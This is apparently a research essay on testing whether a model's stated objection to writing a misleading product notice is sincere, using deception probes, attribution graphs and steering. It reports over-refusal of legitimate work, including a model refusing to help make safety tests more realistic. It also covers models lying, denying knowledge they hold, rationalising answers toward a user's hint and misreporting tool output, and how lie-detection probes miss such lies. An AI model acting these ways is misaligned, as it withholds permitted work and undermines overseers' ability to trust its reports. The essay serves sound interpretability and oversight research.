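The claim that the heater notice would mislead people fits the benchmark's definition reasonably well. In separate conversations, the assessor can show the model the notice and the safety report, and ask what a customer would believe after reading the notice and whether that belief would be true. The assessor doesn't ask the model to write anything or hint at an objection. The claim in the model's objection matches its belief if it consistently answers that customers would wrongly think the heater safe, and is a lie by the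 benchmark's standard if it consistently answers that the notice misleads nobody. The assessor can label claims about many notices this way, then measure how well a probe separates the honest claims from the lies.

The employee's remark, "this feels a bit off," complicates the labels because it may persuade the model that the notice is misleading. The model would then be stating what it believes when it objects, even though it answered differently in the neutral conversation. The assessor should therefore also ask the factual questions with the remark included.

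Probes are less reliable here because the objection is itself about deception. Al Zami and colleagues report that earlier probes responded to deception-related scenarios, among other things, rather than to lying itself, and Natarajan and colleagues note that probes often flag fiction and role-play. An honest sentence about misleading customers might therefore score highly because of its subject. To check, the assessor can have the model sort marketing texts into misleading and accurate ones and explain each choice, keep the explanations that match the model's settled beliefs, and see how many the probe flags. If it flags a tenth of them at a cutoff meant to flag 1% of ordinary replies, that cutoff is far too low for this purpose.

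In the evaluation, the lack of an answer key matters less for a lie detector, because a lie depends on what the model believes rather than on what is correct. The assessor can ask the model in neutral conversations whether an assistant should write such a notice, then compare its answers with the objection. Feng and colleagues found that models follow suggestions more readily on questions of value than on questions of fact, so the neutral answers may vary. If they do, the model has no settled view for the objection to contradict, and the assessor should leave the case unlabelled.

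### No labels for "I don't want to"

The self-report has no comparable label. Each of the obvious candidates has a serious flaw:

| Possible label | Problem |
|---|---|
| What the model says about the task in a neutral conversation | This is another self-report and could be wrong in the same way |
| Which tasks the model chooses | A model may avoid a task because it is tedious, and may choose one it would still describe as unwelcome |
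| The task's score on the preference vector | Researchers fit the vector to choices, so it inherits their problems |
| An instruction to feign a dislike | This shows what researchers told the model to say, not whether the dislike was absent |

The first candidate is the one Liars' Bench uses for beliefs. It works for facts because a model that knows the capital of France can say so, but models can be unreliable about themselves even when they have no reason to lie. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B whether it had a hidden objective or a goal it was not meant to disclose, in separate questions, and it said yes to both. In another test, it confessed to behaviours that developers had not trained it to show, such as inventing citations, on 17.5–20% of the questions, compared with 0–2.5% for two Qwen models. If a model reports goals it probably lacks, its calm statement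 that it dislikes writing misleading notices is a poor standard for judging its later statement that it doesn't want to write one.

A deception probe will return a score for "I don't want to write this". But without labels for whether such objections are honest, nobody can tell whether a high score is a correct detection or a false alarm, or estimate how often each occurs. An AUROC of 0.99 on lies about facts does not show how accurate the probe is on objections, because a false report about wanting may not involve the same internal state as a lie about a fact.

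Researchers could try to produce labels by training. Cooney and colleagues trained Qwen models to hold a belief that they deny, for example that the user is female. They then checked whether the belief affected tasks unlike the training examples, such as translating a sentence into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The two versions acted on the intended gender in 60% and 78% of these cases on average. For attitudes, researchers could train one model to avoid a harmless kind of task and another to accept it readily, and then train both to say "I don't want to". They would have to check whether the avoidance carries over to new settings, for example by measuring what the model chooses freely, how much effort it puts in or how soon it ends a conversation.

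Even this design is circular in a way that Cooney and colleagues point out for beliefs. Showing that a model secretly holds a belief is already a form of lie detection, so the test can include only beliefs that some existing method can reveal. A test of insincere objections would likewise leave out any attitude that never affects the model's choices or visible reasoning, though an assessor may most want an internal probe for those cases.

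### Probes trained on one kind of lie

Even if the assessor sets the self-report aside and uses a probe only on the factual claim, the lies the probe was trained on will still differ from the lie in question. Work since Liars' Bench suggests that this difference often matters more than how sophisticated the probe is.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared several kinds of probe on Mistral-Small-24B. An ordinary logistic-regression probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 on the convincing game at a deep layer. On denials of knowledge, that probe and four alternatives, all trained on other lies, scored between 0.12 and 0.19, so they consistently ranked honest replies above lies. A probe trained on half of the denials scored about 0.95 on the other half, which shows that the activations did separate the two groups. Moustafa and colleagues also trained probes on fabrications,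 omissions, exaggerations or a mixture of all three. No single type was best on every dataset, and the mixture was not best on any.

Probes work somewhat better when they are built for the kind of deception being tested. Natarajan and colleagues wrote prompt pairs for specific kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. Probes built from the standard prompts had an average AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.721 for the single pair that did best on separate validation data. Choosing the best targeted pair for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the results. The largest gain was on a dataset in which models under pressure deny facts they know, where the standard probe scored 0.374 and a probe built from prompts about lying under pressure scored 0.697.

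For the heater objection, one prompt in a matched pair might tell the model to report only dislikes it has, and the other might tell it to claim dislikes it lacks. The assessor could build a probe from such pairs in an afternoon, but the probe would have the fourth problem in the table of labels. It would detect an instruction to pretend, and nobody instructed the model to pretend about the notice.

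Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, measured the difference between instructed and uninstructed lies by giving Llama-3.1-70B scenarios that either told it to deceive or only gave it an incentive to. The directions for the two settings had a cosine of about 0.5, compared with 0.01 expected by chance, so they share a component but are far from identical. Probes trained on uninstructed lies detected instructed ones with an AUROC of 0.999, while probes trained on instructed lies scored 0.918 on uninstructed ones. They were much worse at identifying the kind of lie, correctly labelling only 16% of the uninstructed fabrications and 39% of the omissions.

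Luikham also found that a probe trained on uninstructed lies separated them from honest replies with an AUROC of 0.981 when it used the tokens of the reply, but only 0.604 at the end of the prompt. An assessor would therefore have to apply a deception probe to the tokens of the objection, where the activations also reflect its wording and tone.

In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained only on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an average AUROC of 1.000, and the result held when the prompts were equally long. Probes also transferred between role-play lies and a bluffing game. But the models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and all the lies were instructed, so these results don't show that a probe would also detect lies told for other reasons, as an assessor needs it to.

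Lies that a model has learned in training are even harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues first tested detectors on prompted lies across 31 models and found that more capable models' lies were generally easier to detect. They then tested their trained Qwen models, whose lies are mostly denials about themselves. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) fell from 0.85 to 0.52. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the problem was the cutoff for classifying a reply as a lie. The probe also did no better than chance when a prompt, instead of training, made the model keep the user's gender secret, so this kind of lie was enough to defeat the probe even without training.

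A probe used with a follow-up question retained more of its accuracy. Cooney and colleagues asked the model "did you lie in the last message?" and read the activations at its yes-or-no answer. The probe's accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65 on the trained models. An assessor could adapt this method by asking "Did you mean that?" after the heater objection, but only after all other measurements, because of the risk of persona drift.

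### Denials of knowledge, the nearest published case

The lie in these datasets most similar to an insincere "I don't want to" is a false "I do not know the answer" in reply to a user with a harmful purpose. In both cases, the model avoids helping by making a false statement about itself. Whether a model dislikes a task is harder to check than whether it knows an answer, and if probes are unreliable at detecting false claims of ignorance, they are unlikely to do better with false claims of dislike.

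Al Zami and colleagues studied these denials in most detail on Llama 3.3 70B, using a dataset of 139 lies and 2,000 honest answers. The benchmark's standard probe, read at layer 20, had an AUROC of 0.12. A probe trained by the same recipe at layer 40 had an AUROC of 0.936, but it flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's cutoff. That cutoff came from replies to ordinary instructions, and the lies fell below it even though they scored higher than most of the honest answers.

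The 0.936 is also less impressive than it seems, since the text rule that checks only for a denial of knowledge scores 0.916. On the replies with identical wording, the layer-40 probe fell to 0.779. That is still above 0.733, the top of the central 95% range for random directions, so the probe was picking up something besides the words of the reply, possibly differences between the questions.

The researchers then tried directions based on role-play. Earlier work had subtracted the average activations of honest characters, such as a fact checker, from those of deceptive ones, such as a spin doctor. Al Zami and colleagues added ten roles concerned with knowledge. Four know the answer but claim not to, three don't know it, and three know it and give it. The widened direction averaged 0.899 across Llama's five datasets, compared with 0.778 for the probe at the same layer. Directions widened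 with randomly chosen roles sometimes improved as much, so the improvement may not come from the content of the new roles.

On the denials, these persona directions mostly tracked wording. The direction built only from the new roles flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest claims to know the answer. When every reply had the same words, the three main persona directions scored between 0.712 and 0.721, within the range of random directions. They also stayed within the random range on Qwen, but one exceeded it on Mistral. A direction built from characters who pretend to be reluctant could fail in the same way, by flagging "I don't want to" whether or not the model means it.

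The direction built from identical denials after answerable and unanswerable questions did better on these replies. Al Zami and colleagues call it the knowledge direction, and its AUROCs on the four models were:

| Model | Knowledge direction | Top of the range for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
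| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The Gemma figure is based on 34 lies. On Llama, the knowledge direction was not clearly better than the ordinary probe, and on some other datasets it ranked honest replies above lies. It is far from a dependable detector, but it suggests a better strategy for assessing objections. An assessor can measure the thing the statement is about instead of searching for a general state of lying. If a model claims not to know something, the assessor can measure its knowledge, and if it claims not to want a task, the nearest available measure is the preference vector, read on matched versions of the request.

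In a small steering run, Al Zami and colleagues subtracted the knowledge direction while Llama answered hazardous questions under no pressure to lie. Its denials of knowledge rose from 5% to 70%, although it still gave the answers when tested on them. Random directions of the same size raised denials by at most 10 percentage points. The researchers regard the result as only suggestive, but it shows how a model's report about itself might change while the ability it describes does not. A model's stated objection could likewise change while its task choices stay the same.

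In Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection competition, a combination of the widened persona direction and the knowledge direction would have ranked 16th of 30 on the eight datasets the researchers could read. An ordinary probe at the same layer would have ranked fifth.

### What a flag is worth

An assessor can't decide what to do with a flagged objection from AUROC. That decision depends on what share of lies the detector catches, what share of honest statements it flags, and how common insincere objections are. Al Zami and colleagues set cutoffs separately for each dataset so that 1% of its honest answers were flagged. The best of their six detectors then caught an average of 47% of the lies on Llama, and no detector did better on any other model.

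Suppose 5% of a model's objections are insincere, and the detector works as well on objections as it did on Llama's lies. Both assumptions are generous guesses made for the sake of the arithmetic. The probability that a flagged objection is insincere is then:

P(insincere, given a flag) = (0.05 × 0.47) / (0.05 × 0.47 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0235 / 0.0330 ≈ 0.71

Among 10,000 objections, 500 are insincere and 9,500 are sincere. The detector flags 235 of the insincere ones and 95 of the sincere ones. Of the 9,670 it does not flag, 265 are insincere, or 2.7%. A company that dismissed every flagged objection would discard 95 sincere ones and still keep more than half of the insincere ones.

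The calculation for the best detector on each model gives:

| Model | Lies caught | Flagged objections that are insincere | Unflagged objections that are insincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 47% | 71% | 2.7% |
| Gemma | 43% | 69% | 2.9% |
| Mistral | 23% | 55% | 3.9% |
| Qwen | 3% | 14% | 4.9% |

On Qwen, a clean result would lower the assessor's estimate from 5% to 4.9%, which is hardly worth the effort of running the probe.

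The share of objections that are insincere matters as much as the detector. With Llama's figures, a flagged objection is 32% likely to be insincere if that share is 1%, and 92% likely if it is 20%. Nobody has measured the share, and measuring it would require the missing labels.

The 1% false-alarm rate is also hard to achieve. Al Zami and colleagues could set it because they knew which answers in each dataset were honest, but an assessor has no verified set of sincere objections. With the cutoff from ordinary instructions instead, Llama's best detector caught 41% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest answers. At those rates, if 5% of objections were insincere, only about 42% of the flagged objections would be insincere.

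Repeated sampling does little to solve this. If the probe flags the heater objection because the reply mentions misleading customers, it will probably flag every sample that does the same, so twenty flags from twenty samples may be no stronger evidence than one.

### What passing the probe leaves open

If a probe does not flag an objection, this shows at most that it detected no conflict between what the model stated and what the model represents. The weakest probes would miss nearly every conflict, so the result means little unless the assessor knows the detection rate for similar statements. The model may also be in a state that the probe's training data did not cover. For example, a dataset of instructed lies about facts contains no examples of a model overstating its reluctance to do a task.

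There may also be no conflict to detect. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that deception probes rely on such a conflict and therefore miss a model trained to regard its behaviour as right. A model trained to believe consistently that every undisclosed product fault betrays customers could object to the short-cord notice and pass the probe. Its objection would be sincere in the sense the probe measures, even though most people would find the view excessive.

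Smith and colleagues describe a simpler possibility with the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. One way to tell is to see whether it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical. "I don't want to write this" could similarly be a phrase the model learned to produce for certain requests, without any belief about what it wants. The phrase would then be neither a lie nor a sincere report, and there would be no reason to expect a deception probe to respond. The assessor can test for this by varying whether the phrase could accomplish anything, for example by telling the model that a colleague has already written and sent the notice, and that it only needs to file a copy. A learned phrase should appear about as often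 as before, while an objection to deceiving customers should change to fit the new situation.

The model would also pass the probe under several of the other explanations for the heater objection. A model that refuses out of habit, or that has accepted the employee's view, need not assert anything it disbelieves. A model playing a whistleblower may pass or fail, depending on how far the role has changed what it represents as true. The probe therefore helps test only one of the rival explanations, insincerity, and it is most useful when a different kind of test agrees with it. If the probe flags the objection and the model also picks the heater notice over equally tedious harmless tasks whenever it can choose freely, insincerity becomes a serious possibility. If the model avoids the notice in every such choice, the flag more likely reflects the subject of the conversation.

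## Tracing one objection through the model's features

Preference vectors, refusal directions and deception probes each reduce the model's state to a score. These scores may not show how different causes combined in one reply, such as whether the hidden danger contributed more to the heater objection than the employee's unease did. An attribution graph can help, because it maps which features influenced each other and the output on a single prompt. Building one takes much more work than running a probe, and the map is always incomplete, so it is best kept for important objections that the earlier tests left unresolved.

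### How researchers build a graph

A model's feed-forward blocks are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) replaces these blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates them using features, only a few of which are active at any token. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's block and all later ones. The transcoder is trained to reproduce the blocks' outputs, with a penalty for using many features at once.

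The replacement model imitates the original only roughly. In a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, in a test that excluded the easiest ones. When researchers study a particular prompt, they add error nodes, which contain whatever the features failed to reproduce, and fix the attention weights at the values the original model used on that prompt. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original, but it may compute that output differently.

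With attention fixed, the effects of features on each other simply add up:

effect of feature s on feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

input to t = sum of all the effects on t

If a "danger" feature has an activation of 3 and its connection to a "harmful request" feature has a weight of 0.5, the "danger" feature adds 1.5 to the "harmful request" feature's input.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. Ameisen and colleagues' pruning program typically keeps about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes still remain, so researchers group features with similar meanings and roles by hand. They then suppress or activate a group in the original model and check whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

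Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step did affect the answer. An assessor would look for a similar intermediate step between the heater's danger and the decision to decline.

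Assessors can try this on some open models with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that computes the graphs and runs the interventions. Many attempts are likely to fail. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes.

### From a danger to a refusal

The published case most like the heater notice is a request for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Claude will advertise either product separately, but mixing them creates a toxic gas, so the model has to infer the danger. The graph for the first word of the refusal ran from features for the dangers of mixing the chemicals, to features for harmful requests, to features for refusing. Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed different groups of features:

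| Features suppressed | What Claude wrote |
|---|---|
| Dangers of bleach and ammonia | The advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful request | Something closer to a public safety announcement than an advertisement |
| Conversation between a human and an assistant | An immediate warning instead of the usual refusal |

Suppressing the harmful-request features removed the immediate refusal, but Claude still represented the danger and did not write the advertisement as asked. An assessor could run the same test with the heater notice. If the model wrote a notice that disclosed the danger once its refusal features were suppressed, its representation of the danger would be affecting more than its habit of refusing.

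Across 200 harmful prompts, Lindsey and colleagues found several dozen features that consistently influenced refusals. Features for particular harms fed into features for harmful requests in general. The researchers suggest that the model learns about particular harms in pretraining and that later training connects them to refusal. This fits the late appearance of the refusal direction in OLMo-3.

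A graph can also show whether a behavior comes from a general aim or a trained habit. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model trained to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, which are systems that score replies during training. The model often ended poems with a verse about the poem itself, although trainers had never directly rewarded this. Suppressing the features for reward-model bias lowered the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. Trainers had directly rewarded the model for adding chocolate to recipes. In that case, the strongest paths bypassed the bias features and led directly to chocolate from features for herbs and other ingredients. A trained habit of objecting to defect notices might likewise appear as a direct path from "product defect" to declining, with no step that represents what customers would believe.

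The reasons a model gives may or may not match such a path. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* describes borderline requests that Gemma-2-2B normally carries out, including one about a laboratory experiment with a new bacterium. Activating a feature for infectious disease made the model refuse. In a comment on the post, Arditi agreed that models often rationalise their refusals afterwards, but said that the stated reasons here seemed to match the activated features.

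### Working backwards from a user's answer

Lindsey and colleagues also traced a case in which the user's opinion shaped the model's reasoning. They asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and added that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude cannot calculate that cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied that by 5 to get 4, and confirmed the user's answer. In the graph, Claude got the 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5.

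Suppressing any of the five groups of features on this path lowered the probability of the digit 8 from 67% to 9% or less. When the researchers changed the user's answer to 1, 2 or 3, Claude's working ended in that number instead. When they replaced the cosine with the square root of 0.64, Claude calculated the root itself and gave the correct answer, whatever the user claimed.

A model could also work backwards in the heater case, starting from the employee's apparent wish for an objection and arriving at the claim that the notice would mislead people. Its written reasoning would look principled, but the graph would show a path from the employee's remark to the stated reason. The comparison is loose because Claude could not do the calculation, whereas a model can usually work out what a notice leaves unsaid. The researchers also had a clear guess about what they would find when they chose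 the example, so it does not show how well the method works when nobody knows what to look for.

A model's account of its own process can be wrong even without pressure from a user. Claude said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, but its graph showed one path estimating the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit.

### Why the model attended to the remark

Because the attention weights are held fixed, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. In the cosine example, the graph shows how the user's hint of 4 affected the answer, but not why the model used it at all. An assessor testing for deference most needs that explanation, and opinion heads might supply some of it.

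Another of Lindsey and colleagues' cases shows that holding attention fixed can hide a feature's main effect. A user disguised a request for weapon-making instructions as a word puzzle. Claude began to comply, then started its next sentence with "However" and refused. The researchers suppressed features that mark the start of a new sentence. With attention fixed, Claude still refused, usually without the "However", so the features seemed to affect only the wording. When the researchers suppressed the same features but let attention change, Claude carried on complying. The features were necessary for the refusal, but they worked mainly by changing where the model attended.

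*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) introduced a way to explain attention weights in terms of features and add the explanations to the graph. A preliminary study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) used this approach on 129 two-choice questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered them all correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the user first stated a harmful purpose.

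In about 93% of cases, a feature for "correct answer" was still more active on the right option. The attention heads that normally select that option did not attend to it. The researchers traced this failure to a feature that is active when Claude refuses a harmful request and offers an alternative. Steering against that feature restored accuracy to 93%. An ordinary attribution graph would have left out this mechanism. Similarly, a model might represent the heater notice as acceptable or unacceptable but give a reply that does not reflect that judgment, because other features redirected its attention.

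### Feature-based audits in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 examines a refusal with stated reasons, which is closer to an objection than most published cases. A user asked for code to make safety tests more realistic, so that the model being tested could not recognise them as tests. Claude refused, reasoning that the task was deceptive and would undermine safety evaluations. The second reason was odd, because more realistic tests would improve the evaluations.

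Before Claude replied, features for harmful, illegal and deceptive behaviour became active on the user's text, starting around the words about keeping the model from noticing the test. Anthropic concludes that Claude refused because it represented the task as harmful. The researchers had worried that the odd reason Claude gave was a cover story, but they found no features for concealment or false excuses at that point, except those already active on the prompt.

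This is good evidence that the model represented the request as harmful internally, not only in the wording of its reply. It is weaker evidence about what caused the refusal, since Anthropic does not report suppressing the features. Some of the features might represent the request's topic, because the user was asking for help deceiving a model. The model may also have represented the task as bad because of surface cues. Anthropic found that refusals like this one seemed to come from overreacting to patterns common in attempted misuse, such as users explaining at length why their request is legitimate.

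The same system card reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Opus 4.6 often completed safety research tasks while stating its disapproval. An assessor would learn more about objections by tracing one of those replies than by tracing another refusal, because the features for declining would not dominate the graph.

In another case, a tool returned 492 for a mathematics problem whose correct answer was 491, and Claude reported that the tool had returned 491. Features for deception were active, so Anthropic initially suspected a deliberate lie. An attribution graph instead showed two competing paths, one from the tool's result and a stronger one from an answer Claude had already calculated while reading the question. The deception features became active after Claude gave the number, so they may have been a response to the discrepancy rather than its cause. An assessor who finds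 an "ethical concern" feature active during the heater objection should also check whether it came before the decision.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses graphs to trace only what training changed between a base model and a version trained to reason. The graphs identify features that make the trained model write "Wait" before reconsidering. Some of these features take their input directly from the prompt's tokens, which suggests that they rely mainly on representations the base model already had. The same method, applied to a pretrained model and its assistant version, might show whether training taught the assistant to evaluate defect notices or only connected an existing representation to the words of an objection.

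### A hypothetical graph for the defect notice

Suppose the model's reply to the uneasy employee begins with "I", and the next token is either "won't" or the "'ve" of "I've drafted". Let Δ be the logit of "won't" minus the logit of "'ve". Because effects in the graph add up, an assessor can trace Δ back through the features. In this invented example, Δ is 5.0, and part of it passes through a group of features for declining:

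| Source | Through "decline" | Directly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Customers misled" | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| "User is uneasy" | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Wording typical of fraud | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Business drafting task | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Error nodes | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Total | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

Each figure in the "decline" column is a source's share of the input to the "decline" group multiplied by that group's effect on Δ. "Customers misled" supplies half of that input, and the group adds 4.0 to Δ, so this path contributes 0.5 × 4.0 = 2.0.

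The remark may matter more than the danger, even though the danger's initial total is higher (2.2 to 1.4), because the remark may also help activate "customers misled". Suppose a quarter of that feature's input comes from "user is uneasy" and the rest from the text about overheating and not mentioning it. Then 0.25 × 2.2 = 0.55 of its contribution also depends on the remark, which raises the remark's total to 1.95 and lowers the danger's to 1.65.

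Of the remark's contribution, 0.55 passes through a representation of what happens to customers, as one would expect if the model had treated the employee's unease as a clue. The other 1.4 bypasses that representation and looks more like deference. The error nodes contribute 2.0, more than the difference between the danger and the remark on either count. Nobody can trace that part to the prompt, so the graph alone cannot establish whether the danger or the remark mattered more.

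The graph does make predictions that the assessor can test in the original model by setting groups of features to zero:

| Features set to zero | Predicted Δ |
|---|---|
| None | 5.0 |
| "User is uneasy" | 3.05 |
| "Customers misled" | 2.8 |
| Both | 1.4 |

Δ stays above zero in every row, so the model should still favour "won't". An assessor who recorded only whether the model declined would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that neither group mattered. The measured values should also differ from those from suppressing random features with similar activity.

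Each intervention needs two runs, one with attention fixed and one with it free to change. Suppose suppressing "user is uneasy" lowers Δ to about 3 with attention fixed, but to −1 when attention can change. The remark would then affect Δ largely by directing the model's attention, perhaps towards the words about overheating. The graph would have shown some of that effect as coming from the danger.

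A swap like the one from Texas to California would be a more specific test. The assessor takes the features for customers' beliefs from the version of the request that discloses the danger, and puts them in place of "customers misled" in the original. If the objection depends on customers being misled, it should weaken, and the model should give a different reason for any objection that remains. If the model still objects in the same words, that feature group probably does not have the role its label suggests.

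### Errors in reading the graph

Researchers name a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. Someone hoping to find a "customers misled" feature may give that name to one that responds to product recalls or complaints about companies. Even an accurately named feature can be only partly relevant. One of the Texas features in the Dallas example is active on text about the state's law and government, which had little to do with the question.

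Grouping features also involves judgement. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), human experts derive the final circuit from each graph, and different experts might draw it differently. *ADAG* (2026) groups features and describes the groups automatically. This makes it harder for researchers to fit the groups to an explanation they favour, though the descriptions can still be wrong.

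A better check is to count the texts on which a feature is active. Lindsey and colleagues tested the feature for reward-model bias on 100 short texts. It was active on all of them when they appeared in a conversation with an assistant, but on only one when they appeared alone. An assessor could count how often the "customers misled" features are active on 100 notices that hide a danger and 100 that disclose one, all for products other than heaters. The assessor should finalize labels and groups before any intervention, as Lindsey and colleagues did.

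Transcoders can also misrepresent a path. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model with a known mechanism, in which the transcoder turned a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps while still matching the model's behaviour. There is preliminary evidence of similar problems in real language models. If this happened with the heater request, a chain from the danger to misled customers to declining could appear as a direct connection from "overheat" to declining, which would make a considered evaluation look like a reaction to a word. Comparing the graph with a second one, built with a separate transcoder for each layer, could reveal the discrepancy.

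A graph also doesn't show why a feature stayed inactive. If the model writes the dangerous notice for an approving employee, the graph of that reply won't show what kept an objection from forming. The assessor has to compare the prompt with one that does produce the objection. Lindsey and colleagues did this for the disguised weapon request. Two features related to harmful requests were active on the key word, but at only about 30% and 10% of the levels they reached when the user asked openly.

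An intervention can succeed even when the graph explains little. Lindsey and colleagues traced why Claude says it cannot answer questions about people it doesn't recognise, and changed its answers by altering the features involved. But the changes often had to be many times larger than the features' normal activity, and strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make Claude refuse to answer about Michael Jordan. The researchers take this as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism. An assessor should therefore report how large a change it took to affect the heater objection.

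Finally, each graph covers one token of one reply to one prompt. The graph for "won't" concerns the decision to decline, so the word "mislead", which gives the reason, needs its own graph. That graph might show that the model chose its reason only after declining. The word "want" in "I don't want to write this" also needs its own graph, which would show what promoted the word but would not establish that the model wants anything.

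To generalise, the assessor needs graphs for many wordings of the dangerous and harmless requests, and needs to decide in advance what counts as a path through "customers misled". If only five of twenty graphs are interpretable and four of those contain the path, the result is four with the path, one without it and fifteen unknown. Reporting it as four of five would assume that the fifteen untraced objections work like the five traced ones.

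## What it shows when steering creates or removes an objection

Suppose an assessor finds a vector that controls the heater objection. Adding it makes the model object to the harmless short-cord notice, and subtracting it makes the model write the dangerous notice without complaint. Some people would conclude that the objection was never the model's own, since anyone with access to the activations can turn it on and off. Others would conclude that such reliable control proves the vector represents a real evaluation.

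An objection can be sound even if steering removes it. Everything a model writes depends on its activations, so any output, including a correct answer about the capital of France, will disappear under some change to them. Dismissing an objection for that reason would mean dismissing everything the model knows. Steering can also create an objection when the vector represents nothing about the task. For example, steering Gemma with a refusal direction made it describe yoga as dangerous.

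### Silencing an objection without changing the judgement

Steering can remove an objection, whatever its source, by disabling the step that turns the model's verdict into words. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3, the model's refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, but its score on moral questions hardly changed (from 0.75 to 0.73), so it could still judge the requests it no longer refused.

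The assessor can look for the same gap in the heater case by suppressing the vector and asking the model, in a separate conversation, whether a company should send such a notice. If the model still says no, the intervention removed the expression of the objection but left the judgement in place. If the model now approves of the notice, the vector may carry part of the evaluation, or the intervention may have damaged something the model uses for both judging and declining. Removing the refusal direction from Llama-3.1 also lowered its moral accuracy, which could be explained in either way.

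### Different vectors with the same effect

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested steering vectors for five traits in two models. Vectors that pointed in quite different directions changed the models' behaviour in the same way. It concludes that steering works, but that a vector's effect on behaviour cannot show which concept the vector represents.

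Suppose, for example, that an activation has two numbers and the later layers use only the first. Adding (1, 0) or (1, 3) then has the same effect, although the cosine between the two vectors is only 0.32. If the second number tracks product defects, an assessor might label (1, 3) "disapproval of hidden defects", even though the part of the vector that tracks defects has no effect.

One vector may also be too few to remove an objection. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that a single direction is enough to control safety refusals, but that even five together did not reliably capture refusals in general contexts. An objection to a business notice may be more like those general refusals than like a refusal to help build a weapon. If so, failing to remove the objection with one vector is weak evidence about whether an evaluation produced it.

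### Effects through an unused pathway

A vector can even succeed by a route that the model never uses on ordinary prompts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that simply copies its input x. It has three internal numbers:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only the third number affects the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

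A run with input 1 has h = (1, 0, 1), and a run with input 3 has h = (3, 0, 3). Suppose activity from the input-3 run is patched into the input-1 run, but only along the direction halfway between the first two numbers, (1, 1, 0)/√2. This changes h to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, exactly what an input of 3 would give. The direction therefore appears to carry the input, but the patch produced this output by changing the second number from 0 to 1, and left the third unchanged.

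Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and stops after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model predicts "Mary", partly by tracking which name came first. The researchers searched automatically for a direction that would make the model behave as if the names had swapped places. They searched once in a feed-forward block that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and once in the residual stream. The scores below show how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above that it reverses.

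| Location | Direction found by the search | Same direction without the part that later components ignore | All activations at that location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

Patching one direction in the feed-forward block seemed to have a large effect, but replacing all of the block's activations had almost none, and that small effect was the opposite of the one expected. Most of the direction's effect also disappeared when the researchers left out the part of it that cannot influence the output by itself. In the residual stream, the same three patches had similar effects, as they should if the direction carries the information the model uses. The search could find an effective direction even after the researchers had replaced the feed-forward block's weights with random numbers.

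Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the three-number network, since describing the same network with rotated coordinates turns the misleading direction into the faithful one. But they argue that real models are different, because the alternative description would have to mix activations from separate components.

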